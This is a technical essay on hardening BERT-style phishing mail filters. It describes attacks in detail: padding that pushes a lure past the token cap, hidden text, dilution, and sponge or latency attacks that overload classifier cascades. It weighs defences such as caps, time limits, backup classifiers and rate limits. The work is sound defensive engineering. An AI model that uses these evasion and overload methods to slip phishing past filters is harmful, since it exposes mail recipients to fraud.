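The main objection to truncation is that a sender can put harmless text first and the lure after the cut. Khan and T measured this with the version of Laya trained on long documents. With a 512-token window, its accuracy was 75% when the decisive passage started at token 400 and 28%, about the same as guessing, when it started at token 500. A sender could therefore hide a lure from such a filter with 500 tokens of padding, or roughly 400 words.

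Accuracy drops less abruptly when the cut falls inside the passage. It was 28% with none of the passage in the window, 48% with two fifths of it and 76% with all of it. A lure of several hundred tokens is therefore harder to hide completely than a single link.

Padding after the lure has a different effect. When the passage started 100 tokens into the document, accuracy stayed at 67% whether the document had 400 tokens or 2,000. The phishing attachment described earlier had a huge comment after the working page, and a filter that keeps only the beginning would remove most of that padding. Padding that fits inside the window can still lower accuracy. In a window large enough for the whole document, 800 tokens of notices after the passage lowered the released version's accuracy from 79% to 62%. A lower cap can therefore improve detection when the lure comes first.

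The model's confidence barely indicates whether the important passage was cut off. Khan and T tested whether confidence could separate documents that had lost the passage from those that still contained it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three versions of the model scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The version trained on long documents was at least 90% confident on 59% of the documents whose passage was cut off, and 65% of those confident answers were wrong. A mail filter that delivers messages when the model is confident could therefore deliver a lure that was pushed past the input limit.

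A record of whether truncation occurred is more useful because it identifies every truncated message, but it also flags many whose important part was at the beginning. In the study, the whole passage was still in the text that was kept for two thirds of the truncated documents. When a message is flagged, the filter should therefore read another window, up to its limit, instead of treating the message as spam.

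If a filter keeps both ends of a long message, the sender has to put the lure in the middle to avoid detection. *Catching the Phish* (2019) shortened emails of more than 1,000 tokens to pieces from the beginning, middle and end, which leaves two gaps where a sender who knows the rule can hide a lure. If the filter selects pieces at random, the sender can't be sure which ones it will read. Suppose a filter reads the first window of a 20-window message and four of the other 19 at random. It has a 21% chance of reading a lure that occupies one of those 19. That is too low to rely on for one message, but the filter would detect many in a campaign of thousands. To reproduce a verdict, the operator would have to record which windows the filter read.

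Raising the cap forces the sender to add more padding, but it also raises the maximum computation a message can require. It doesn't prevent dilution either. When Khan and T surrounded the passage with 800 tokens of text resembling the model's usual inputs, the version with long-document training scored only 44%, even though nothing was cut. It scored 76% when the padding was office notices, which were similar to the padding in its training documents. Phishing senders who copy real business mail may produce the more harmful kind of padding.

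Displacement can also affect the sender's address and the subject line, either of which may reveal the fraud. Two of AdaPhish's four truncation modes give the body priority over both, so a long enough body can push them out. Reserving a fixed number of tokens for the address and subject line would prevent this.

Senders can use only so much visible padding, because few people will read several hundred words to reach a link. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails and found that extortion threats had the longest visible text, with a median of 2,272 characters. That is about 570 tokens, slightly more than one BERT window. Counting only visible text, at least half of the messages of every type would therefore fit in two windows.

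### Removing hidden text first

If the filter removes hidden text before it truncates the email, a sender can no longer use that text to push the lure past the cap. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined 386 phishing emails that people had reported to a French organisation in 2024. They found meaningful hidden text in 15.3% of the emails and long random hidden strings in 15.1%. They suggest that the random strings may disrupt tokenisation and that some may be meant to exhaust the parser.

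The result depends on which hiding methods the filter recognises. Park and colleagues removed HTML elements with the `hidden` attribute or the style `display:none`. Dalmiere and colleagues also found text with zero font size, text in the same colour as the background and text hidden with `visibility:hidden`. A filter that used only Park and colleagues' rule would miss these. Detecting text in the background colour takes more work because the filter has to determine the background behind each piece of text.

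Removing invisible text can also restore words the sender has broken up. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a button appears to read "Download SSA Document", but the HTML contains the invisible number 33191 between its letters. Unless the number is removed, the tokeniser produces many fragments and the model does not receive the words the recipient reads.

In 21% of the emails that Dalmiere and colleagues examined, the plain-text version differed from the HTML version that most mail programs show, and was often harmless. The plain-text version normally comes first, so a filter that joins the two and keeps the beginning may read only the plain text. *ChatSpamDetector* (2024) describes a filter built on generative models that simplifies any email of more than 3,000 tokens by deleting the plain-text version and removing HTML tags that contain no text. The same method would work for a BERT-style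 classifier.

*VBSF* (2025) proposes a more thorough method, which turns the email into an image, as a mail program would display it, and extracts the text with character recognition. This excludes hidden text however the sender hid it, and it recovers words inside pictures, which carried the main message in 47% of Dalmiere and colleagues' sample. But they warn that character recognition takes substantial computation at scale. A long email also produces a tall image, so this method needs a cap on image size.

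Removing hidden text requires parsing, and the parser needs its own byte cap. A sender can exploit that cap too, by putting a megabyte of hidden text before the lure so that the filter truncates the message before reaching the lure. The filter should therefore treat a message over the byte cap as unclassified, not as clean. If very few legitimate messages exceed the cap, the operator can hold or refuse all messages over it with little disruption to legitimate mail.

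### Choosing a cap

The average length of mail is a poor basis for a cap, because a few very long messages can distort it. In one of the five public email collections used in *Debate-Driven Multi-Agent LLMs for Phishing Email Detection* (Nguyen, Childress and Yin, 2025), the average length was 3,545, but three quarters of the emails were no longer than 1,630. The researchers dropped the longest quarter of each collection, 4,266 emails in all, to fit the models' limits, so their accuracy figures of 98% to 99% did not measure performance on long mail.

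Percentiles of text length are useful for setting a cap. TrackShield sets its caps at the 99th percentile of normal traffic, and Khan and T recommend measuring real texts with the model's own tokeniser and choosing a window above the operator's chosen percentile. Before measuring, the operator of a mail filter should remove hidden text and signatures of known bulk templates only if the live filter will also remove them. If it won't, the sample will be shorter than the text the filter has to process.

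Suppose an operator measures 10,000 legitimate messages and finds that 1,200 exceed a limit of 510 tokens (1 window), 480 exceed 1,020 (2 windows), 90 exceed 2,550 (5 windows) and 10 exceed 9,180 (18 windows). The last column shows how many maximum-length messages per second would use up the spare capacity of a filter that is idle half the time.

| Windows | Legitimate messages cut | Longest time | Messages per second to fill spare capacity |
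|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12% | 44 ms | 11.4 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 88 ms | 5.7 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 220 ms | 2.3 |
| 18 | 0.1% | 792 ms | 0.6 |

If truncation changes the verdict on one truncated message in 20, the one-window cap causes 60 errors per 10,000 legitimate messages and the five-window cap about five. Going from five windows to 18 would prevent about four more errors, but an attacker would need only about a quarter as many messages to overload the filter, so five windows would be a reasonable choice here. Limiting the extracted text to 64 kilobytes would keep the tokeniser's work small and leave ample room for 2,550 tokens of ordinary mail, which take up about 10 kilobytes in English.

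A cap that is too high may go unnoticed in normal operation. In Khan and T's timings, a short text took 113 milliseconds with a 512-token limit and 112 with a 4,096-token limit, because the software processed only the tokens present. A batch of eight texts of the maximum length took 206 milliseconds with the lower limit and 2,971 with the higher one. An operator therefore needs to test with full-length messages to see the difference. The exact times are uncertain because other jobs were using the same graphics card.

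An operator who needs only 512 tokens may also do better with an older model. Sounack and colleagues measured 98,100 tokens per second for the original BERT on texts of that length, 29% more than for ModernBERT.

A cap based on one percentile for all mail can unfairly truncate some kinds of mail more often than others. If the tokeniser needs 1.8 times as many tokens for some languages, a 2,550-token cap admits only as much text in those languages as a cap of about 1,400 tokens would with a better-suited tokeniser. The operator should check the share of truncated messages separately for each common language, and for newsletters, threads and personal mail. The sample used to set the cap should contain only mail known to be legitimate. If the filter recalculates its cap automatically from everything it receives, an attacker can raise the cap by sending long messages.

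## Time limits and cheap filters before the model

A length cap can't stop a short message from hanging the parser, so a filter also needs a time limit. Shumailov and colleagues propose one as a general defence against sponge examples. Before deploying a model, the operator measures how much time or energy it uses on ordinary inputs and sets a cut-off. The system returns an error for any input that exceeds it. They expect this to be enough against many attacks meant to drain a battery. For systems that must answer on time, such as self-driving cars, they advise designing for the worst case and providing a fallback.

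A mail filter that reaches its time limit still has to deliver, defer or refuse the message, whereas a translation service can return an error and let the customer try another sentence.

### What a time limit adds

A time limit works even when the operator has not foreseen the cause of the delay. Damian (2025), in *Cannot find stalled SpamAssassin rule*, quotes a log in which SpamAssassin reached its limit during a group of tests and skipped the rest. The preceding log line is a warning about clearing old entries from the filter's word database. The delay may therefore have come from routine maintenance, in which case a cap on message length would not have helped.

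The time already spent on a message is still lost, however. If a filter is idle half the time and stops processing each message after 2 seconds, an attacker can use up the spare capacity with one sponge message every 4 seconds. With a 300-second limit, one every ten minutes is enough.

The limit must also stop the work itself, as well as the wait for a result, and SpamAssassin's timer can't stop a runaway regular expression. In *MySQL Bayes and timeout in amavisd*, an operator reported that while the database behind the spam filter was overloaded, Amavis spent more than two hours on one message despite a 120-second limit. Postfix had its own 125-second limit and rejected messages, but Amavis kept running. This is only one operator's account, but it shows why a parser or database lookup should run in a separate process that the operating system can kill.

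A graphics card adds a similar problem, because once it has started a batch, dropping one message usually saves nothing. The card finishes the calculation anyway. The filter should therefore check each message's deadline before forming the batch. Stopping between steps can also harm other messages. The survey of latency attacks by Gu and colleagues describes image software that abandons the remaining images in a batch when time runs out. If a mail filter did this, one slow message would leave the legitimate messages behind it without a verdict.

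### Choosing the cut-off

The length cap handles long legitimate messages, so the time limit can be well above the time the slowest of them takes. In the earlier example, a message of five windows takes 220 milliseconds, and a 2-second limit is about nine times that. A limit at the 99.9th percentile of processing times for ordinary mail would cut off one message in 1,000, which is 8,640 a day at 100 messages per second.

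The operator should measure these times on the machine that will run the filter, during its busiest hours, and again after changing the model or hardware. Shumailov and colleagues' test results differed by up to a factor of ten between similar servers, so a cut-off copied from another machine could be far too low.

The effect of a time limit also depends on whether the clock includes time spent in the queue. Suppose it does, and the filter in the earlier example receives 150 messages per second, 15 of them long. After about six seconds of overload, the wait exceeds 2 seconds, and from then on nearly every message expires, including the short legitimate ones. If the clock covers only processing, no message expires, but mail may arrive hours late.

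A filter can limit both processing time and queue time, and respond differently when a message exceeds each limit. If a message exceeds the processing limit, something about the message or its handling is unusual, and the operator may want to hold it. If a message expires in the queue, the system is overloaded and the message is no more suspicious than any other, so the filter should remove it from the queue and get a verdict from another source.

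### A backup classifier

That source can be a cheaper classifier. The classifier is best run first, with its result saved, because a backup that starts only after the deadline adds work when the system is already late. It should also run on different hardware from the main model, or the same queue will delay both.

A backup can be quite accurate without reading the text. *CT0* (2026) tested several ways of detecting phishing on 1,000 emails. A check of domains and hosting, with no neural network, caught 83.8% of the phishing and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the legitimate mail. The best neural system caught 92.6% but wrongly flagged 6.8%. A long body can't slow the simpler check, which doesn't use the body, but a phishing message sent through a reputable provider may pass it.

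Small neural networks are another option. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) trains one to imitate MobileBERT, a compact version of BERT, and aims for low, predictable delays at mail gateways. *AURA* (2026) describes CatBERT, a compressed BERT that still detected 87% of fraudulent emails after an attacker replaced keywords. These models also process the text, so they need length caps too.

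Exim, another mail server, lets an operator mark one spam scanner as a backup, to be used only if all the others fail. The default time limit for connecting is two minutes, so a message could wait that long before the backup receives it. If an overloaded scanner still accepts connections, Exim may not switch to the backup.

A backup gives the attacker a new reason to cause delays. If the main model misses 7.4% of phishing and the backup misses 16.2%, as in *CT0*, a sender who delays the main model past its time limit roughly doubles the chance of getting through. Gu and colleagues warn more generally in their survey that a safety fallback can become a target. The filter can reduce this risk by using the backup only for clear cases and deferring the rest with a temporary failure.

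### How much a pre-filter saves

A pre-filter also runs before the model, but its purpose is to reduce the model's workload. Postfix's *POSTSCREEN README* recommends using the defences that need the fewest resources first and the more demanding ones only on what remains. It describes four layers: a single lightweight process that screens connections, checks on SMTP commands, simple pattern matching, and heavy content filters. The first layer blocks infected computers and other spam robots, to which the README attributes about 90% of all spam.

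The checks use different information. Sender reputation requires only a network address. Authentication confirms which domain sent the message, so the filter can recognise regular correspondents, but an attacker can authenticate a domain too. A linear classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, requires the text but does very little arithmetic per word.

If the cheap check takes *c*, the model takes *C*, and the check passes on a share *p* of the messages, the average time per message is

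c + p·C

In the earlier mixture, 90% of messages take the model 5 milliseconds and 10% take it 44, so *C* averages 8.9 milliseconds. Suppose a linear classifier takes 0.2 milliseconds per message and settles 60% of messages, regardless of length. The average falls to 0.2 + 0.4 × 8.9, or about 3.8 milliseconds. At 100 messages per second, the filter's utilisation drops from 89% to 38%.

The arrangement saves time only if *p* is less than 1 − *c*/*C*. This is easy to achieve with a linear classifier but harder when both stages are large models. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) suggests using a decision model called Jev for routine email and a language model for doubtful cases, but did not build or test this combination. In the study's measurements, the language model cost only about 2.2 times as much per message as Jev. At that ratio, Jev would have to settle at least 47% of messages for the combination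 to save money.

Pre-filters need limits too. In SpamAssassin's *Bug 6633*, a user reported that the Bayesian filter, which uses statistics about individual words, took so long on very wordy emails that the whole scan timed out and the mail arrived unfiltered. The user asked for a limit on the number of words the filter processes. A reply suggested turning the filter off or skipping large emails instead, but either would weaken spam detection.

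### If the attacker controls *p*

The sender can influence *p*, which the formula treats as a property of the mail. An attacker who wants to burden the model can write messages that the pre-filter can't clearly classify as good or bad. For those messages *p* is 1, and the mail filter does slightly more work than it would without the pre-filter.

In the example, a full-window message that reaches the model takes 44.2 milliseconds, which is 12 times the new average, compared with 5 times the average without the pre-filter. The amplification factor has more than doubled, but the attacker now has to send more messages to overload the filter, because the pre-filter has freed capacity. The table shows how many full-window messages per second would use up the capacity that ordinary mail leaves.

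| Setup | Used by ordinary mail | Attack messages per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 89% | 2.5 |
| Pre-filter, same hardware | 38% | 14 |
| Pre-filter, half the hardware | 75% | 2.8 |

A pre-filter therefore protects the system if the operator keeps all the hardware, but selling half of it removes nearly all the protection. In *Postfix, past present and future*, Venema (2011) advises software designers, "Don't improve the common case at the cost of the worst case", and gives Postfix's content filter as an example.

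The more selective a pre-filter is, the more an attacker can undo its time savings. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured a cascade, a series of increasingly slow stages, on security logs. Of 422,509 events a day, only 85 reached the language model. The early detectors took 11 microseconds per event and the faster of two language models took 0.9 seconds, so the average time per event was about 0.19 milliseconds. If an attacker could push 1% of the events through to the model, the average would rise to 9 milliseconds, 47 times as much.

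Laboratory attacks have raised *p* greatly. In *GateDrain*, Gu and colleagues attacked the image system described earlier, in which a small model on the user's device sends doubtful images to a server. Normally 46% of images went to the server. With full knowledge of the small model, they raised this to 99.9%. With only a substitute model to practise on, they reached 69%. When they could see only whether an image went to the server, and could try up to 30 altered versions of each, they reached 88.5%. The average computing time per request rose from 13.9 to 28.7 milliseconds, consistent with the formula.

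*GateDrain* also showed that an attacker who can choose the input doesn't need to alter it. By drawing eight ordinary images and submitting one on which the small model has low confidence, the attacker succeeds 99% of the time. A mail sender can choose messages just as freely. In the example, 40% of ordinary messages reach the model anyway, so an attacker who copies ordinary mail will get many to the model even without knowing which ones will reach it. In *GateDrain*, the attacker can tell which inputs reach the server because its answers take over 20 milliseconds longer than local ones. This is harder with mail, because a mail server's replies reveal little about the filter's timing.

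A phishing sender may not want to raise *p*. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes the conflict in attacks on cascades of language models. Passing an input to later stages uses more computation, but the stronger model may correct the mistake that the attacker caused in the weaker one. A phishing message does best if the pre-filter accepts it outright. The sender gains from reaching the model only if the message can overload it and the system then delivers mail unchecked.

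### Bounded Escalation

Gu and colleagues use the name Bounded Escalation for the combination of priority and limits described earlier. Each sender can make a burst of five requests, and this allowance refills at one and a half times the normal rate. Logged-in users go first, and half of the 64 places in the queue are reserved for them. An optional limit caps requests from all other users combined at about 15 per second.

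The table gives results for an attacker using 250 identities. Delay is the 99th-percentile delay among the honest users' requests that the server accepted.

| Defence | Delay | Honest requests refused (users not logged in) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without overall limit | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with overall limit | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The survey by Gu and colleagues summarises this as a fall in delay from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds and a rise in refusals from 2.8% to 52.1%. The 1.7 seconds comes from the undefended system, which had a refusal rate of only 0.8%, but the 2.8% comes from the defence without the overall limit.

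The refusal rate was high because requests arrived about twice as fast as the limit allowed. The attacker sent 25 requests per second and honest users who had not logged in sent about six. The limit admitted about 15 of those 31, refusing about half of each group's requests. The attacker still used 59% of the server's work, compared with 68% with no defence. Raising the limit to 32 per second cut refusals to 3%, but the delay rose again to about 1.5 seconds.

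In a separate set of runs, the overall limit alone gave a delay of 94 milliseconds and refused 52%, nearly the same as the full defence. When the limit was loose, the other parts of the defence shortened the wait for logged-in users. At 32 requests per second, they waited 76 milliseconds with the full defence and 1,623 milliseconds with the limit alone.

The simulation processed small photographs one at a time and left out network delays and batching, so its exact delays don't apply to mail. But a shared allowance is divided the same way in both cases. If an operator limits how much mail from strangers may reach the model, an attacker who can pose as many different strangers will take most of that allowance.

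In the image system, falling back on the small model lowered the estimated accuracy for all honest users from 89.7% to 85.5%. A mail filter has better options for refused messages. It can fall back on its backup classifier, or it can defer doubtful messages and retry them when the load falls. With deferral, honest mail from strangers would usually arrive late instead of being badly filtered.

Spare capacity also reduces the delay an attack causes. Without a defence, delay increased tenfold at 50 requests per second, near the server's limit, but 2.7 times at 40 and only 1.6 times at 30. Adding hardware provides this spare capacity without refusing any requests.

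Per-sender limits work better if they count computation instead of messages, since sponge messages can stay under an ordinary rate limit. Bounded Escalation counts a request towards the sender's limit only if it goes to the server. A mail filter could similarly count the windows that each sending domain's messages use, so that a five-window message uses as much of the limit as five short ones.

### Detectors and simple checks

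Another approach is to detect hostile messages and discard them. In the best-known negative result, Liu and colleagues tested three detection methods against the puzzles from *ReasoningBomb*. The first combined a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, with a second language model that checked whether the prompt was meant to cause excessive reasoning. The second checked the first 2,000 tokens of the response, and the third used both methods. The puzzles got past them 99.8%, 98.7% and 98.4% of the time, respectively.

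The same input check caught every prompt from two older attacks, AutoDoS and Engorgio, and raised no false alarms on two sets of ordinary questions. Engorgio's prompts are gibberish, whereas *ReasoningBomb* produces short, natural puzzles. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) likewise describes perplexity filters as effective against gibberish but not against its own plain-language prompts.

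These results provide little evidence about length checks on a fixed-depth classifier. The detectors had to predict from a short prompt how much a model would write, whereas a length check only counts the tokens in a message. A sender can't disguise that count the way they can disguise the message's purpose.

A check on the ratio of tokens to characters is easier to evade. In Shumailov and colleagues' example, the correctly spelt word has 0.25 tokens per character, the misspelling has 0.44, and the string of letters and slashes has 1. A limit of 0.5 would catch the string but not the misspelling. An attacker who stayed just under that limit would need about 1,040 characters to fill BERT's window, instead of 510 at one token per character. The extra 530 characters are easy to add, and enough ordinary prose would fill the window too.

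The ratio check also catches legitimate mail. If ordinary English has 0.25 tokens per character, a language that needs 1.8 times as many tokens per character has 0.45, and a few long order numbers could take a message over the limit. The check is better used to lower a message's priority than to refuse the message. The same applies to a check for hidden text, which is common in newsletters. A token cap limits the model's work more reliably than either check.

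The *ReasoningBomb* results matter more for early-exit and generative filters, because the amount of computation they do depends on the text's meaning. A detector for these filters would have to recognise difficult text, which is roughly what the tested detectors failed to do. The detector could also use more computation than it saved.

### An order of controls

The checks that use the fewest resources should generally come first, but each limit must come before the step it protects. The following order combines the Postfix layers with the caps and time limits discussed so far.

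| Step | Control | Failure it covers | What still gets past |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reputation checks and per-sender limits | Floods from spam robots and single senders | Attacks through many reputable accounts |
| 2 | Byte caps on the message and its parts | Huge messages, markup and comments | Short text that triggers a parser fault |
| 3 | Parsing and tokenising in a process with a time limit | Faulty regular expressions, malformed HTML | Messages that stay just under the limit |
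| 4 | Linear or domain-based classifier, with its own cap | Obvious spam; no verdict when the model is late | Ambiguous messages |
| 5 | Token and window caps | Long or repeated passes through the model | Many messages at the maximum length |
| 6 | Limits on the model's queue, with room for known senders | One group of senders delaying everyone | Delays for honest strangers |
| 7 | Overall deadline and fallback rule | Unforeseen delays and several slow steps in a row | Weaker filtering or late mail |

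The fixed limits at steps 2, 3 and 5 deserve attention first because they cap the work per message. They may be enough for a small organisation with a half-idle server. The queue rules at step 6 are worth the extra complexity mainly where the model often runs near capacity.

The overall deadline is necessary because separate limits add up. Five steps limited to 2 seconds each can take 10 seconds together, which is more than Rspamd's 8-second default. The survey by Gu and colleagues makes this point about pipelines in general. An attacker can stay within every local limit and still overload the system unless something tracks the total.

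### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look effective because the attack wasn't designed to get past it. In *GateDrain*, Gu and colleagues tried 12 ways of cleaning up images before the small model saw them, such as compression, added noise and blurring. Against the original attack, the best method reduced the share of images sent to the server to 85.6%. Once the attackers took the clean-up into account, at least 99.8% of the images went to the server with every method.

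Bounded Escalation with its overall limit held up better when the attackers spread requests over as many as 2,500 identities, kept each identity just under its allowance, or sent requests in bursts. The delay for logged-in users stayed below 90 milliseconds, and the attackers' share of the work never exceeded 59%. The server still refused 20% to 52% of honest requests from users who had not logged in. The researchers did not let the attackers optimise images, identities and timing together.

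Defences are rarely tested against adaptive latency attackers. The survey concludes that none of the defences it reviewed had been tested this way. This overlooks the tests in *GateDrain* but is true of most of the field. TrackShield, the video defence with a cap before each matching stage, was tested only against attacks designed against other systems. None of these tests used a mail filter.

An operator can run a simple test by writing the message that an informed attacker would send. With the limits used here, that message would keep the parser busy for 1.9 seconds, just under the 2-second limit, and then fill five windows. The model would spend only 220 milliseconds on it, so the parser's limit determines how many such messages it takes to overload the system. If legitimate mail never needs more than 100 milliseconds of parsing, lowering that limit to 200 milliseconds would force the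 attacker to send about ten times as many messages to tie up the parser.
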